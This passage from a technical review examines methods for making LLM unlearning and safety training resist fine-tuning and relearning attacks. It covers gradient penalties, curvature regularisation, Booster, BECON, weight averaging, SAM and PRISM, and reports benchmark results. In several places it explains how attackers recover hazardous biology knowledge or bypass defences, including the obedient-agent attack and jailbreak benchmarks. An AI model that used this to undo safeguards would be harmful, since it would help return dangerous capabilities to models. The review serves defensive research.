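Karakida and colleagues proved that all three calculations give the same gradient for a linear model with squared error, because its curvature is constant. The advantage of uphill steps must therefore come from nonlinearity. In a simple nonlinear model where each coefficient is a difference of two squared weights, they found that the penalty favours solutions with only a few large coefficients. An uphill step strengthens this effect, and a downhill step weakens it. This may help a classifier generalise, but it has no obvious connection to resisting an attacker.

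### A problem with Adam

Zhao and colleagues found that gradient penalties can interfere with the way Adam rescales its steps. They trained vision transformers, which are image classifiers with an architecture similar to that of language models, gradually raising the learning rate from a low starting value. This warm-up gives Adam time to estimate gradient sizes reliably. For the largest model on CIFAR-10, adding the penalty raised the test error from 10.8% to 12.4%.

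Their explanation is that the penalty makes the gradients shrink quickly at the start of training, while Adam is still collecting its estimates. In a simplified model with random gradients, they proved that Adam's step sizes vary more when the gradients shrink faster. Leaving the penalty out during the warm-up and adding it afterwards reduced the error to 9.4%, lower than without any penalty.

The penalty did harm only in some cases. It made almost no difference to the same model on CIFAR-100, and it helped the smallest model on CIFAR-10. It also helped every model trained without a warm-up. SAM is a special case of Zhao and colleagues' formula, so the harm is not a reason to prefer SAM to a gradient penalty.

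It is unclear whether the problem occurs in unlearning. Zhao and colleagues trained new classifiers for 300 epochs, whereas unlearning starts from a finished model and may last only 125 steps. A developer could check this by leaving the penalty out of the first few steps.

### Curvature regularisation

Curvature regularisation penalises the change in the gradient directly. Fan and colleagues write it as

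ℓ_CR(θ) = ℓ_f(θ) + γ‖∇ℓ_f(θ + μv) − ∇ℓ_f(θ)‖

Here μ is the length of a short step along the gradient, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. For small μ, the added term is about γμ‖Hv‖. Researchers had already used a similar penalty to protect image classifiers against altered inputs. That penalty measured curvature with respect to the input instead of the weights.

Fan and colleagues argue that SAM also drives ‖Hv‖ towards zero, because training converges to a point where the updates stop. Their approximation does not quite support this, because the update g + ρHv is zero when Hv = −g/ρ, which makes ‖Hv‖ equal to ‖g‖/ρ. With ρ = 0.01 and ‖g‖ = 0.1, ‖Hv‖ would be 10. Curvature regularisation does not depend on this argument, because it adds the change in the gradient to the loss.

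The curvature term can be low where the gradient is large, and high where the gradient is small. The loss ℓ(x) = 5x has no curvature, so the term is zero everywhere, but its slope is always 5. An attacker can move along it at a constant speed for as long as the straight slope continues. The loss 50x² has a slope of only 0.1 at x = 0.001, but its curvature is 100, so the slope reaches 10 after a move of about 0.1. A gradient penalty would therefore have more effect on the first loss, and curvature regularisation on the second.

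The curvature term also measures curvature only along the gradient. In the example valley, ‖Hv‖ is about 70.7 at (0.01, 1) but 1 at (0, 1), on the valley floor, where the gradient points along the gentle direction. The valley has the same shape at both points. Training can therefore lower the term by turning the gradient away from a steep direction without making that direction any flatter. An attacker whose data produce a different gradient could still move along the steep direction.

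The part of the Hessian that a penalty reduces may also matter. Dauphin and colleagues tested penalties on the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Penalising only the Gauss-Newton part improved ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. Penalising the whole Hessian helped little, as did training with random weight noise, which is the same idea as randomised smoothing. They conclude that directly reducing the other, nonlinear part of the Hessian harms generalisation. Fan and colleagues' curvature term includes both parts but measures them only along the gradient.

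### Limiting the attacker's first step

Several defences against harmful fine-tuning penalise how much a single attack step could lower the loss on harmful answers, ℓ_h. During safety training, Booster, the defence of Huang and colleagues, simulates a small step on harmful data and penalises the resulting drop in the harmful loss. With a step of length ρ, the training loss is

ℓ_align(θ) + λ[ℓ_h(θ) − ℓ_h(θ − ρv)]

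ℓ_align is the ordinary safety-training loss, and v is now the unit gradient of the harmful loss. The minus sign before ρv makes the step go downhill, as the attacker's training would. To first order,

ℓ_h(θ) − ℓ_h(θ − ρv) ≈ ρgᵀv = ρ‖g‖

so Booster's added term is approximately a gradient penalty on harmful data.

Booster differs from SAM in the second-order term of the expansion. SAM's loss exceeds the current loss by about ρ‖g‖ + ½ρ²vᵀHv, while Booster's drop is about ρ‖g‖ − ½ρ²vᵀHv, so upward curvature increases SAM's value and reduces Booster's. In the example valley, a downhill step of length 0.1 from (0.01, 1) overshoots the floor and raises the loss from 0.505 to 0.616, which makes the drop negative. Subtracting the curvature term suits a defence against harmful fine-tuning, since an attacker who overshoots makes less progress.

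*Antibody* arrives at almost the same term by defining the sharpness of the harmful loss as

ℓ_h(θ) − min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ_h(θ + δ)

The term measures how far the harmful loss could fall nearby, whereas the sharpness in SAM measures how far a loss could rise. *Antibody* estimates the minimum with one downhill step of length ρ, which gives Booster's expression again. The method differs from Booster in changing the strength of the penalty at every step. If s is the gradient of the sharpness and b is the gradient of the safety-training loss, the strength is

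λ_t = max{0, (a_t − sᵀb) / ‖s‖²}

where a_t sets how much progress the update must make in reducing sharpness. For example, let s = (1, 0) and a_t = 2. If b = (3, 1), ordinary safety training already makes enough progress, so λ_t = 0. If b = (0.5, 1), the formula gives λ_t = 1.5, and the combined update b + λ_t s is (2, 1), which just meets the requirement. Keeping λ_t constant turns the method back into Booster.

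BECON, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, includes a similar "plateau" term that gives more weight to some harmful examples than to others. For each example i in a batch, the program measures the change in loss after the simulated step, Δ_i = |ℓ_i(θ) − ℓ_i(θ − ρv)|. The example's weight w_i is proportional to exp(Δ_i/τ), with the weights scaled to add up to one. The plateau term is then

Σ w_i [ℓ_i(θ) − ℓ_i(θ − ρv)]

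A lower τ concentrates the weight on the most sensitive examples. With τ = 0.1 and two examples whose losses fall by 0.3 and 0.1, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. However, when Nguyen and colleagues used the plateau term alone, the results were close to Booster's.

To train on this term, BECON subtracts the harmful gradient after the simulated step from the harmful gradient before it. For small ρ, this downhill finite difference is approximately ρHv, the gradient of the penalty ρ‖g‖. The program treats v as fixed during this calculation, which introduces no first-order error because v already points along g, so rotating it slightly doesn't change gᵀv to first order. Karakida and colleagues got better classifiers with uphill steps, but a downhill step is the natural choice for this defence because it samples the region the attacker will enter.

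Nguyen and colleagues argue that a small harmful gradient does not by itself mean the model is close to having learned the harmful answers. If every curvature of the harmful loss lies between σ_min and σ_max, both positive, then

‖g‖² / (2σ_max) ≤ ℓ_h(θ) − ℓ_h* ≤ ‖g‖² / (2σ_min)

where ℓ_h* is the lowest possible harmful loss. With a gradient of length 0.1 and σ_min = 1, the model is within 0.005 of the minimum. With σ_min = 0.0001, it could be as much as 50 above it. A language model's loss has directions of negative curvature, so the inequality does not strictly apply, but it shows how a long, nearly flat slope can combine a small gradient with a high loss.

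Flattening the harmful loss is harder while the model still refuses than after it has learned to comply. The gradient for a token is the error in the model's predicted probabilities multiplied by the sensitivity of its outputs to the weights. If the model gives almost no probability to the first token of a harmful answer, the error there is large. While that probability stays low, training can shrink the token's gradient only by making the outputs less sensitive to the weights or by making the effects of different errors cancel.

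The penalty also acts only near the weights that the developer releases. Nguyen and colleagues derived a lower bound on the harmful loss that remains after an attack, assuming positive curvature and plain gradient descent. The bound subtracts a weighted sum of the squared gradient lengths along the attacker's path. Gradients must therefore stay small well beyond the starting point to slow the attack, but the plateau term covers only a distance ρ from it.

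## How does weight averaging work, and who can use it?

Weight averaging (WA) replaces the final weights of a training run with an average of weights from different points in the run. SAM and gradient penalties change the gradient at each training step, whereas plain averaging changes only the final weights. A developer can average before releasing a model, and a fine-tuning provider can average while training on a customer's data. The provider's averaging protects a model by keeping it close to its safe starting point, but it offers no protection once the weights are public.

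### Two ways to average

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) comes from Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*. They typically trained an image classifier in the ordinary way for about three quarters of the usual time. They then held the learning rate constant, or cycled it between a high and a low value, so that the weights kept moving. At the end of each epoch or cycle, the program added the current weights θ to the average:

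θ_SWA ← (n θ_SWA + θ) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of sets of weights already in the average, and every set counts equally.

An exponential moving average (EMA) gives more weight to recent steps:

m_t = (1 − a) m_{t−1} + a θ_t

The newest weights get a share a of the average, where a is between 0 and 1. Weights from k steps ago have a share of a(1 − a)^k. With a = 0.01, the newest weights make up 1% of the average and those from 100 steps ago about 0.37%. If the average begins at the starting weights, those weights still have a share of about (1 − a)^t after t steps.

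### Averaging out the noise

Each training step uses one batch of data, so its gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient on all the data. At a constant learning rate, this noise keeps the weights moving around a minimum without settling there. If each saved set of weights differs from the minimum by an independent random amount with variance s², the average of n sets differs from it with variance s²/n.

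The valley ½(100x² + y²) has its minimum at (0, 0). If the saved positions scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each weight, the expected loss at a single position is 0.505 and the gradient's length is typically about 10. Averaging 25 independent positions cuts the standard deviation to 0.02, the expected loss to 0.020 and the gradient's length to about 2. The curvature stays at 100 across the valley and 1 along it. On such a loss, averaging would slow an attacker's first steps, but the slope would still steepen just as quickly as the weights moved away from the minimum.

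However, successive positions are not always independent. Plain gradient descent multiplies a deviation by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the curvature in that direction, and then the batch adds fresh noise. With η = 0.01, the factor is 0 across the valley and 0.99 along it. A thousand successive positions therefore count as a thousand independent ones across the valley, but only five or six along it. Saving weights once per epoch spaces the positions out, so they are closer to independent.

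The noise can be large in a real network. Izmailov and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-100 at a fixed learning rate for 300 epochs. From epoch 140 onwards, the individual networks were about 65% accurate, but a network using the average of their weights was 81.7% accurate. The same type of network reached 80.8% with conventional training, in which the learning rate falls towards the end.

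### When the average is also flatter

Averaging can reach a flatter point only if the curvature varies from place to place. The loss w⁴ has a flat floor and steep sides, with a curvature of 12w², which is 12 at w = 1. If the saved positions are typically 1 away from the minimum, the average of 25 is typically 0.2 away, where the curvature is 0.48. In contrast, the loss √(1 + w²) has a curvature of 0.35 at w = 1 and 1 at the minimum, so averaging would lead to a sharper point.

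Izmailov and colleagues argue that neural networks resemble the first case. In a simplified model of training, the positions are random draws from a bell-shaped distribution around the minimum. With millions of weights, nearly every draw lies at about the same distance from the minimum, because the many small deviations add up to almost the same total each time. The weights therefore move around the edge of the good region without entering the middle, and their average falls inside. When the researchers shifted the weights of trained networks in ten random directions, the loss rose more slowly around averaged weights than around conventionally trained ones.

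Averaging can also reach a flatter point when the valley is asymmetric, meaning that the loss rises steeply on one side of the minimum and gently on the other. He, Huang and Yuan (2019) proved in *Asymmetric Valleys* that, in one-dimensional valleys like this, the average ends up on the gentle side if the learning rate is large enough for the weights to jump back and forth. For example, suppose the slope is −1 to the left of zero and 0.1 to the right, and the learning rate is 1. From −0.05, one step takes the weight to 0.95. It then takes ten steps of 0.1 to return to −0.05, and the cycle repeats. The average of the 11 positions is 0.45. An attacker who tries to raise this loss by following the gradient from 0.45 climbs the gentle side, where the slope is a tenth as steep, because reaching the steep side would mean going downhill first.

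He et al. found asymmetric directions around every image classifier they examined. They also trained an averaged network further at a low learning rate. On CIFAR-100, this raised one network's training accuracy from 97.5% to 99.1% but lowered its accuracy on new images from 80.7% to 76.6%. The loss had no bump between the two points, so the averaged network had been partway up the gentle side of the same valley. Ordinary further training moved it off that slope, which is a bad sign for a defence against fine-tuning, although this network was descending its training loss, whereas a relearning attacker climbs the forget loss.

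It is uncertain how common such valleys are in language models. He and colleagues traced much of the asymmetry to batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network using statistics from the current batch. Averaging only the batch-normalisation weights, 1.4% of the total, helped more than averaging the same number of other weights. Llama-2 and Zephyr instead use normalisation that does not depend on the batch.

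The same experiments show that plots of the loss can mislead. When He and colleagues plotted the loss along random directions, two networks in the same valley appeared to be in different minima, one wide and one narrow. The smoother surface that Fan and colleagues plotted around their averaged model could likewise come from a better position in the same valley. A better position could still help, since a model far from the steep side has to change more before the slope gets steeper.

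Weight averaging relies on the averaged weights being close together. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives a bound for two sets of weights a distance D apart. The loss at their midpoint exceeds the mean of their two losses by at most LD²/8, where L is an upper limit on the curvature of the loss. With L = 100, this bound is 0.125 for D = 0.1 and 12.5 for D = 1. Weights from a single run are usually close enough for averaging to work.

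### Averaging before release

Fan and colleagues apply the SWA formula to checkpoints (saved sets of weights) from different points in the unlearning run. In their tests, the averaged model resisted relearning better than plain NPO but less well than SAM. Their results list weight averaging as an alternative to SAM, but their formula takes the checkpoints from the SAM-based unlearning problem, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from averaging alone.

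The noise argument only partly fits unlearning. An unlearning run starts at the original model, which still has the dangerous knowledge, and moves away from it. If a weight moves evenly from 0 to 1 during the run, the equal average of its positions is 0.5, halfway back to the original model. The developer therefore has to leave out the early checkpoints. Before the attack, Fan and colleagues' averaged model and plain NPO both scored 0.74 on unlearning effectiveness, so averaging did not visibly undo the forgetting.

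Developers already routinely average checkpoints in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, but they do it to improve the model rather than to defend it against fine-tuning attacks. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 688 billion weights. Its released base version is an average of the last six checkpoints, taken about 1.6 billion tokens apart, with newer checkpoints counting more. The base model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) was also a merge of checkpoints, though merging helped less as the learning rate fell near the end of training, which makes sense because a lower learning rate also reduces the noise.

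Averaging can even take the place of lowering the learning rate. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that merged checkpoints from a constant learning rate could match a model trained with a falling one. *WSM* (2025) connects the two mathematically. An average of checkpoints equals the oldest checkpoint plus every later update, each multiplied by the total share of the checkpoints that come after it. For four equally weighted checkpoints,

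(θ₀ + θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃)/4 = θ₀ + ¾d₀ + ½d₁ + ¼d₂

where d₀ is the change from θ₀ to θ₁, and so on. The later updates count for less, as they would under a falling learning rate. The match is inexact because a run that really slowed down would have passed through different weights and computed different gradients.

In *QAM*, Wang, Kong and colleagues (2026) choose the shares so that the average exactly matches the slower run on any quadratic loss under plain gradient descent. They tested the rule on checkpoints from two public language models, with three billion and nine billion weights. The merged model scored higher than the latest checkpoint in 219 of 270 comparisons, although the comparisons reuse the same two training runs and 15 tasks.

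Averaging during pre-training probably does little against fine-tuning attacks, because it acts on the ordinary training loss, and later unlearning and safety training move the weights again. In Tang and Khanna's experiments, smoothing the original training even made image classifiers regain more of what unlearning had removed. A developer who wants this defence has to average during the unlearning or safety training.

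### Averaging during a customer's fine-tuning

In a fine-tuning service, training starts from a model that already refuses harmful requests. The oldest weights are therefore the safest, the reverse of an unlearning run. If an exponential moving average gives the newest weights a share of 0.001 at each step, the starting weights still make up about 37% of the average after 1,000 steps, so the customer receives a model partway between the safe one and the fully fine-tuned one. Someone who has downloaded the weights can avoid this by training without averaging.

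Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, studied how much safety a model loses when customers train it on harmless data. Their main model was Llama-2-7B-Chat, and they also used Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-3B and a three-billion-weight Phi-3. The three main datasets, Dolly, Alpaca and ORCA, contain ordinary instructions with helpful answers. A fourth, AoA, is an attack whose ten examples teach the model to be an "absolutely obedient agent" but contain no explicitly harmful instructions. The results therefore don't show what happens when a customer uploads harmful requests with harmful answers.

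Kim and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model 520 harmful prompts and counted an answer as unsafe if it contained none of the phrases on a list that included "I cannot" and "illegal". They measured usefulness with MT-Bench, which tests how well a model follows instructions and uses GPT-4o to score its answers from 1 to 10. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Training data | Measure | Default settings | Tuned settings | Default settings with EMA |
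|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Unsafe answers (%) | 15.96 | 4.62 | 2.70 |
| Dolly | MT-Bench score | 4.46 | 4.89 | 4.33 |
| Alpaca | Unsafe answers (%) | 18.46 | 8.08 | 3.08 |
| Alpaca | MT-Bench score | 4.98 | 4.67 | 5.38 |
| AoA | Unsafe answers (%) | 45.77 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AoA | MT-Bench score | 3.03 | 3.03 | 4.62 |

Better training settings account for most of the improvement on Dolly. Kim and colleagues varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of epochs and the number of batches whose gradients they combined into one step. Smaller learning rates and larger batches generally gave safer models, and extra epochs made up for the slower learning. The ORCA data needed no precautions, since unsafe answers stayed below 0.2% in ordinary fine-tuning.

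On Dolly, the tuned model gave 24 unsafe answers out of 520 and the EMA model gave 14, only ten fewer. The gap on Alpaca was 26. EMA's practical advantage is that it worked with default settings, so the provider did not have to search for good ones. LoRA, which also limits how far the weights move, reduced unsafe answers on Dolly to 3.72%.

Counting phrases is a crude test, since a model can call a request illegal and then help with it. But a GPT-4o judge ranked the three Dolly models in the same order, with average harmfulness scores of 1.59, 1.34 and 1.02 on a scale from 1 to 5. The models gave unsafe responses much more often on WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Llama-2's share of unsafe responses there fell from 57.5% to 48.9% with tuned settings and to 37.3% with EMA. Qwen's share was lower with tuned settings (66.7%) than with EMA (70.6%).

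Kim and colleagues attribute the benefit to keeping the weights close to those of the original model. Across their runs, models whose weights had moved further from the original gave more unsafe answers. Adding random noise to the weights destroyed the model's refusals before it did much damage to usefulness, which suggests that safe weights occupy a narrower region than useful ones. Averaging the fine-tuned and original weights equally brought unsafe answers below 3% while usefulness stayed fairly steady. A provider could therefore get much of the benefit by averaging once after fine-tuning, without keeping a running average.

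However, the printed EMA formula does not fit this explanation. The best result on Dolly used a setting of 0.25, which in the formula means that each update keeps 25% of the old average and takes 75% from the newest weights. After ten steps, the original model's share would be about one in a million, so the average would follow the current weights almost exactly and could not hold the model near its start. Updating the average less often would make it slightly older and, if anything, safer, but unsafe answers rose from 2.7% to 12.7% when Kim and colleagues updated it every ten steps instead of every step. Both results would make sense if their code mixed the original weights back into the model at each update, because rarer updates would then pull the model back less often. They describe the method as using the original parameters during updates, which is compatible with this. Until someone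 checks the code, the experiment is better evidence for staying near the original weights than for EMA as usually defined.

### Lag and how to correct it

An EMA lags behind the newest weights while they are still moving in a consistent direction. If the weights move by the same amount at every step, the average lags by (1 − a)/a steps, or 99 steps when a = 0.01. A smaller a removes more noise but increases the lag.

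Block and Zhang (2025), in *EMA Without the Lag*, treat the lag as a defect and propose a correction. Their bias-corrected average, BEMA, is

m_t + c_t (θ_t − θ₀)

where θ₀ is the starting weights and c_t is a number that shrinks during training. The added term moves the average further in the direction in which training has already gone.

On a quadratic loss, the right correction removes the lag completely. For example, suppose a single weight starts at 0 and approaches a minimum at 1, with a curvature of 1 and no noise. Time T is the number of steps multiplied by a small learning rate. At T = 2, the weight has reached 0.865, but the equal average of its path is only 0.568. The correct multiplier is 1/(curvature × T), which is 0.5 here. Adding half of 0.865 to 0.568 gives 1.0, the exact minimum. With noise, the corrected average still has the lowest error possible for an unbiased estimate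 in this model.

For a language model, the curvature is unknown and differs between directions, so Block and Zhang use one multiplier for all the weights and shrink it on a fixed schedule. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on a large public set of instructions and tested it on reading comprehension, school mathematics and other high-school subjects. BEMA improved performance faster than EMA and reached better results than EMA or ordinary training. When the correction was too strong, accuracy on reading comprehension collapsed, probably because the loss is not really quadratic.

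A provider who uses averaging to preserve refusals relies on the lag to keep the model near its safe starting weights. BEMA's added term points away from those weights, so it would move the model further from the safe region while helping it learn the customer's task. In an unlearning run, the starting weights contain the dangerous knowledge, so the same term would push the averaged model away from it. That might let a developer include earlier checkpoints without bringing the knowledge back, but Block and Zhang's experiments measured only how well the models learned their tasks.

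## Which technique best protects an unlearned model from relearning?

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) gave the best protection in the most direct comparison, in which Fan and colleagues tested all five techniques on one model against the same attacks. Even with SAM, the attacker recovered part of the removed knowledge. Weight averaging nearly matched SAM against a light attack but lost most of its benefit against a longer one. SAM made much less difference when other researchers tested it on a different dataset.

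### Five techniques on one model

Fan and colleagues removed hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B-beta with 125 steps of NPO, used either alone or with one of the five techniques. They then fine-tuned the unlearned models on 20, 40 or 60 examples from the forget set, and for one, two or three epochs. Each result is an average over five trials.

All five techniques made relearning harder. After relearning from 20 examples, unlearning effectiveness (UE) was 0.70 with SAM and 0.69 with weight averaging, close to the 0.74 that plain NPO scored before any attack. The differences were much larger after three epochs.

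| Unlearning method | UE after three epochs | Accuracy on the hazardous questions | Share of the unlearning that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO with SAM | 0.59 | 41% | 62% |
| NPO with curvature regularisation | 0.52 | 48% | 44% |
| NPO with weight averaging | 0.43 | 57% | 22% |
| NPO alone | 0.37 | 63% | 6% |

In the last column, 0% corresponds to the original model's UE of about 0.345, and 100% to a UE of 0.74. By this measure, three epochs undid almost all of the unlearning in the unprotected model and more than a third of it in the SAM model. The SAM model answered 41% of the questions correctly, well above the 25% it would get by guessing.

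The gap of 0.01 between SAM and weight averaging after 20 examples is too small to matter, because random selection of the 1,273 questions alone gives each score a standard error of about 0.014. The gap of 0.07 between SAM and curvature regularisation after three epochs is harder to explain by the selection of questions. However, the main results are averages with no measure of spread, and repeating the attack does not show how much the scores would change if the developer repeated the unlearning.

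The protection from weight averaging may fade because averaging can make the slope gentler without reducing the curvature, as in the valley example, so an attacker's progress starts slowly and then speeds up. SAM and curvature regularisation both respond to curvature, and both held up better over three epochs. This result fits the explanation, but three techniques on one model are too few to confirm it.

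The printed formula leaves it unclear whether the weight-averaging run also used SAM. The card for the published model, *NPO-Unlearned w/ WA Model on Task "WMDP"*, lists NPO as the method and weight averaging as the smoothing technique, with no mention of SAM. The scores also suggest that the run did not use SAM. If it had, averaging would have lowered UE after three epochs from 0.59 to 0.43, which would be surprising for a technique meant to help. The training code would settle the question, but SAM without averaging performs better either way.

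Fan and colleagues searched for a good strength for each technique, so a developer who picks the settings without a search may get a different ranking. The attacks were also short, and an attacker with the weights can use more than 60 examples or train for more than three epochs.

Fan and colleagues also added SAM to the other two unlearning methods, gradient difference and RMU. They report that smoothing consistently improved resistance to relearning on both the biology data and MUSE, so the benefit does not seem to depend on NPO's loss.

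### Reciting Harry Potter

SAM helped less when the task was to forget the Harry Potter books. At Fan and colleagues' preferred radius, it reduced verbatim recall (VerbMem) after relearning by only about a seventh. A larger radius reduced it further but also made the model lose knowledge it should have kept.

The tests may explain part of the difference. The attacker trains on text from the same books that VerbMem tests, so even a model that had never seen those books would learn to recite some of the text during the attack. The hazardous biology questions are separate from the attack text, so a rise in accuracy on them is more likely to come from knowledge the model already had.

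In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025) used SAM as a baseline for their method, PRISM, and tested it on the same books. They attacked a seven-billion-parameter model with 50, 75 and 100 training steps. The table gives the three scores in that order.

| Unlearning method | VerbMem on the forget set (lower is better) | KnowMem on the forget set (lower is better) | KnowMem on the retain set (higher is better) |
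|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 3.2 / 10.7 / 20.6 | 0.3 / 16.5 / 34.1 | 32.6 / 52.9 / 61.3 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 3.5 / 7.0 / 17.6 | 0.0 / 14.3 / 33.8 | 25.0 / 49.3 / 57.4 |
| NPO with SAM | 3.5 / 8.2 / 15.6 | 0.0 / 13.3 / 35.4 | 8.7 / 29.0 / 60.7 |
| PRISM | 0.7 / 5.4 / 6.8 | 0.3 / 16.8 / 33.0 | 46.6 / 61.6 / 63.2 |

SAM's advantage nearly disappears here. After 100 steps, verbatim recall was about a quarter lower with SAM than with plain NPO, but only two points lower than with NPO plus an ordinary retain loss. After 75 steps, recall was lower with the retain loss and no SAM than with SAM. In a second attack, which used only 100 examples from the forget set, VerbMem scores after 100 steps were almost identical, at 17.4 with SAM and 17.5 with the retain loss.

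None of the methods stopped the attacker from recovering the books' content. After 100 steps, all four models scored between 33 and 36 on KnowMem, which tests answers to questions about the forget set. Yan and colleagues also tested task vectors, a method that subtracts from the weights the change produced by training on the forget set. It barely removed anything, leaving a VerbMem score of 99, and the resulting model scored 34.3 on KnowMem after the same attack. By this measure, the protected models answered about as well as a model that had barely unlearned the books. PRISM's large advantage was in preventing exact recitation, which matters to a copyright holder but would do little to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model.

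The low KnowMem scores after 50 steps are also misleading, because an attacker who stopped there might conclude that the defence had worked when the model only needed more training. The SAM model scored zero on the forget set, but its retain-set score had also dropped, from 32.8 before the attack to 8.7, so it was failing to answer both kinds of question. After 50 more steps, both abilities came back, and the retain score reached 60.7.

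Yan and colleagues found that, in training on the books, SAM with NPO reduced retained knowledge almost to zero if unlearning continued for too long. A developer therefore has to watch performance on the retain set and stop before it falls too far.

The choice of unlearning method made far more difference than SAM did. Yan and colleagues attacked an RMU model with 100 examples for 50 steps, and its VerbMem score jumped from 0.4 to 91.9. Adding latent adversarial training, which prepares a model for damaging changes to its hidden states instead of its weights, did not help, as that model reached 93.9. NPO with a retain loss scored only 3.0 after the same attack. A developer who wants to stop a model from reciting a book would gain much more by switching from RMU to NPO than by adding SAM to NPO.

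These results cannot be compared directly with those of Fan and colleagues. Although both groups used the Harry Potter books, plain NPO had a VerbMem score of 67.5 after Fan and colleagues' attack but 20.6 after the longest attack by Yan and colleagues. PRISM's 6.8 is therefore no evidence that it would beat the 58.4 that SAM achieved in the earlier test. The later experiment tested both methods and so allows a fairer comparison. In it, PRISM did better than SAM on verbatim recall at all three attack lengths but had no consistent advantage on questions about the books.

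### What PRISM adds to SAM

PRISM combines SAM with two other safeguards. Yan and colleagues first train a probe, a small classifier that uses the hidden states at one layer to predict whether the input is undesired or harmless. They also train it on hidden states shifted slightly in the direction that raises its error fastest, to make it more robust to small changes. During unlearning, they add to the NPO loss a term that is low when the probe classifies forget-set text as harmless. They use SAM to search for the nearby weights where this combined loss is highest.

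The other safeguard prevents the forget gradient, g_f, from working against the retain gradient, g_r. At each step, the program replaces g_f with

g_f − (g_fᵀg_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

This removes the part of g_f that lies along g_r. For example, let g_f = (−3, 1) and g_r = (1, 1). Their dot product g_fᵀg_r is −2, so a small step against g_f would lower the forget loss but raise the retain loss. The formula gives (−2, 2), which is at right angles to g_r, so a step against it leaves the retain loss unchanged to first order. The retain loss can still rise because of its curvature, particularly if the step is large.

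Yan and colleagues removed the parts one at a time and repeated the attack on the Harry Potter model.

| Version of PRISM | VerbMem on the forget set after 100 steps | KnowMem on the retain set after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 6.8 | 46.6 |
| Without the probe | 11.1 | 24.4 |
| Without the gradient correction | 15.7 | 1.3 |
| Without SAM | 16.7 | 13.5 |
| Without the probe or the gradient correction | 17.7 | 21.5 |

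SAM helped mainly when combined with the probe and the gradient correction. Adding it to them reduced verbatim recall from 16.7 to 6.8. With neither of them, SAM left recall at 17.7, about the same as NPO with an ordinary retain loss. This may be because flattening the forget loss also disturbs knowledge shared with the retain set, and the gradient correction limits that disturbance. On the knowledge questions, however, the complete method scored 33.0 on the forget set after 100 steps, slightly worse than without SAM (32.3) and clearly worse than without the gradient correction (29.1).

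Yan and colleagues also scored the models before any attack, combining forgetting, retained ability and, on MUSE, privacy. The score is a geometric mean, so a zero on any part makes the whole score zero. On hazardous biology, adding SAM to plain NPO raised the score from 0.32 to 0.44 for Llama-2-7B and from 0.06 to 0.72 for Ministral-8B. Adding a retain loss to NPO instead gave 0.52 and 0.56 respectively, so SAM was the better addition only for Ministral-8B. On MUSE's BBC news articles, SAM scored zero, which Yan and colleagues attribute to poor privacy protection, meaning that an outsider could tell which articles had been in the training data.

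The two groups also disagree about jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get forbidden answers without changing the weights. Fan and colleagues report that smoothing helps against them. In the later test on Llama-2-7B, conversations designed to lead the model gradually towards a harmful answer succeeded 24.1% of the time with SAM and 21.9% with plain NPO, compared with 24.2% for the original model. SAM was also slightly worse than plain NPO when the attacker wrote the first words of the model's answer. Both unlearned models refused every prompt in XSTest, a check for excessive refusal, so some of their resistance to other jailbreaks probably came from refusing too much.

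### Adding BECON to NPO

Nguyen and colleagues reported that adding BECON to NPO gave strong protection on the hazardous biology data. BECON combines an approximate gradient penalty with more uneven curvature. They tested Zephyr-7B-beta and averaged the results over three random seeds.

Three epochs of relearning reduced the UE (the share of hazardous questions answered incorrectly) of plain NPO from 0.74 to 0.49, while NPO with BECON stayed at 0.74. After relearning on 60 examples, plain NPO answered 63% of the hazardous questions correctly (UE 0.37) and NPO with BECON answered 36% (UE 0.64), so BECON prevented most of the recovery.

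BECON's score of 0.74 after three epochs is not directly comparable with SAM's 0.59 in Fan and colleagues' test, even though the model, benchmark and number of epochs were the same. Plain NPO fell to 0.37 in Fan and colleagues' test but only to 0.49 in Nguyen and colleagues', so either the later attack was weaker or the plain NPO model was harder to attack. Nguyen and colleagues ran the unlearning for 250 steps, twice as many as Fan and colleagues, which could have made the model harder to attack. They did not include SAM in their comparison, so their result shows that BECON improves on NPO but not that it improves on SAM.

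BECON might do better because NPO's gradient shrinks as a text becomes less probable, while the attacker's gradient can stay large. SAM's update shrinks with NPO's gradient, so it flattens the loss less strongly as unlearning proceeds. BECON's terms avoid this if they use the ordinary loss on the forget text, as they do on harmful answers during safety training. Testing SAM with the sign-reversed ordinary loss would show how much this matters.

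UE alone cannot show whether a model has forgotten the biology or has stopped working. A score of 0.74 is almost exactly what guessing would produce, so a badly damaged model would also get it. Nguyen and colleagues' relearning plots show only UE, so they cannot rule out that BECON keeps the score high partly by making the model hard to train on anything. The attack was also brief. With one weight update for every four examples, a pass through 60 examples took 15 updates, compared with 50 to 100 in the Harry Potter experiment.

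### Models that describe pictures

SAM also made unlearning more durable in models that describe pictures, which were trained to stop mentioning objects that are not there. Fang and colleagues compared their SAM-based method, SARE, with EFUF, an earlier unlearning method. SARE selects training data the same way as EFUF and uses similar losses, so the comparison nearly isolates the effect of SAM.

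They fine-tuned the unlearned models on up to 140 of the examples that had caused the mistakes. In a separate test, they used LoRA to train the models on about 10,000 examples from the original training data. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that mentioned at least one absent object, as measured by an automatic check called CHAIR.

| Model and method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After relearning from 140 examples | After LoRA training |
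|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, EFUF | 49.4 | 41.8 | 48.9 | 48.2 |
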